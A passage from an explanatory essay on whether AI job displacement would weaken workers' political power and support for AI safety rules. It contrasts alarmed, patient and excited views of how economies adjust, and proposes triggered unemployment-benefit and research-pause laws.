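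People who cannot strike can still have political influence. In many democracies, politicians work hard to protect pensions because retired people vote in large numbers. If displaced workers became a majority of voters, they could in principle tax AI companies and live on the proceeds. Farm labourers in the 1830s had neither the vote nor much alternative work, so their defeat is a poor guide to what would happen in a modern democracy.

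But pensioners are a minority that most workers expect to join, and workers pay much of the tax that supports them. A country in which few people worked would depend on a small number of companies for its revenue. Those companies could threaten to move their data centres abroad, much as large employers do today when governments propose higher taxes. Elections would limit that power as long as governments respected the results, and the intelligence curse is partly a prediction that they might stop. No country has yet tested that prediction, because most working-age adults still work.

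The same loss of power would weaken safety regulation. If citizens could no longer make a government pay them, they would have little hope of making it stop the development of a profitable and dangerous model. Someone who believes in the intelligence curse should therefore want safety laws in place before large-scale displacement, even though displacement might later make more voters want them.

### Whether economies adjust

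All of this assumes that displaced workers stay displaced. Tawil divides informed opinion on AI and work into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to substitute for a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect AI to replace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or more. The "excited" expect it to create more opportunities for human work than it removes. They disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, how quickly firms will adopt it, and how many new jobs will follow.

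Those who are excited about AI can point to a long record of job creation. About 60 per cent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 per cent, partly because the new machines let them make new products. Businesses and consumers who save money through AI will also spend some of it on services that people provide, such as care, teaching and hospitality, and new companies will need staff.

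Whether cheaper services lead to more work depends on how much more of them people buy. If AI halves the hours and price of a contract, law firms need the same number of staff only if clients order twice as many contracts. Tawil doubts that companies would litigate twice as much if legal services cost half as much, though demand for healthcare and software might grow a great deal. When a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one supervisor, shoppers don't buy enough extra food to restore the lost jobs.

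The patient view rests on the difference between doing well on a test and doing a job. Expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as at least as good as professionals' answers on 83 per cent of a set of workplace tasks. In the same month, the best system in a test based on long freelance projects completed only 4.17 per cent of them to a human standard. Developers have since released stronger models, but Epoch AI's November test suggests that the difference remains. Even if a model is right 99 per cent of the time, a person may have to check all its answers if nobody knows which are wrong. Reorganising work around a new technology can also be slow, as it was with electricity, which took factories more than 40 years.

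People alarmed about AI reply that earlier machines took over particular kinds of work and left people to do the rest. AI is improving at many kinds at once, so it may also learn the new jobs it creates. A retrained bookkeeper needs years to become an expert in AI compliance, while developers might need months to build software that does the same work. If they are right, the historical record is weaker evidence, because no earlier machine could learn most new occupations faster than people.

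In the small model, the coalition for limits on AI would weaken if displaced people found new work. Suppose they find comparable jobs after two years and their support for limits returns to 20 per cent. With staggered losses, support peaks at 34.5 points when established office workers lose their jobs, then falls to 27 and 22 as later groups lose theirs. The result is similar when displaced people lose influence, except that they can no longer obtain protection from job loss, whereas people with comparable new jobs no longer need it. In both cases, support for limits falls even though dangerous AI systems are no safer.

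Tawil notes that the three views could come true one after another. Difficulties with adoption might make the patient camp right for several years, until a research breakthrough suddenly caused the job losses that the alarmed camp fears or created the new work that the excited camp expects. Most people in all three camps would support better data, and Tawil proposes pilot schemes for wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when their next job pays less.

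A government could use such data to prepare for sudden change without settling the argument first. Legislators could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits if the jobless rate rises by a set amount, and another that requires developers to pause and submit to testing if AI speeds up their research beyond a set rate. The safety law would need its own trigger because, if AI research is automated first, unemployment could stay low while the danger grew. Companies that expect never to reach the trigger would have less reason to oppose the law. But somebody outside the companies would have to measure the speed of their research, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that inspectors would need a legal right to publish what they found.
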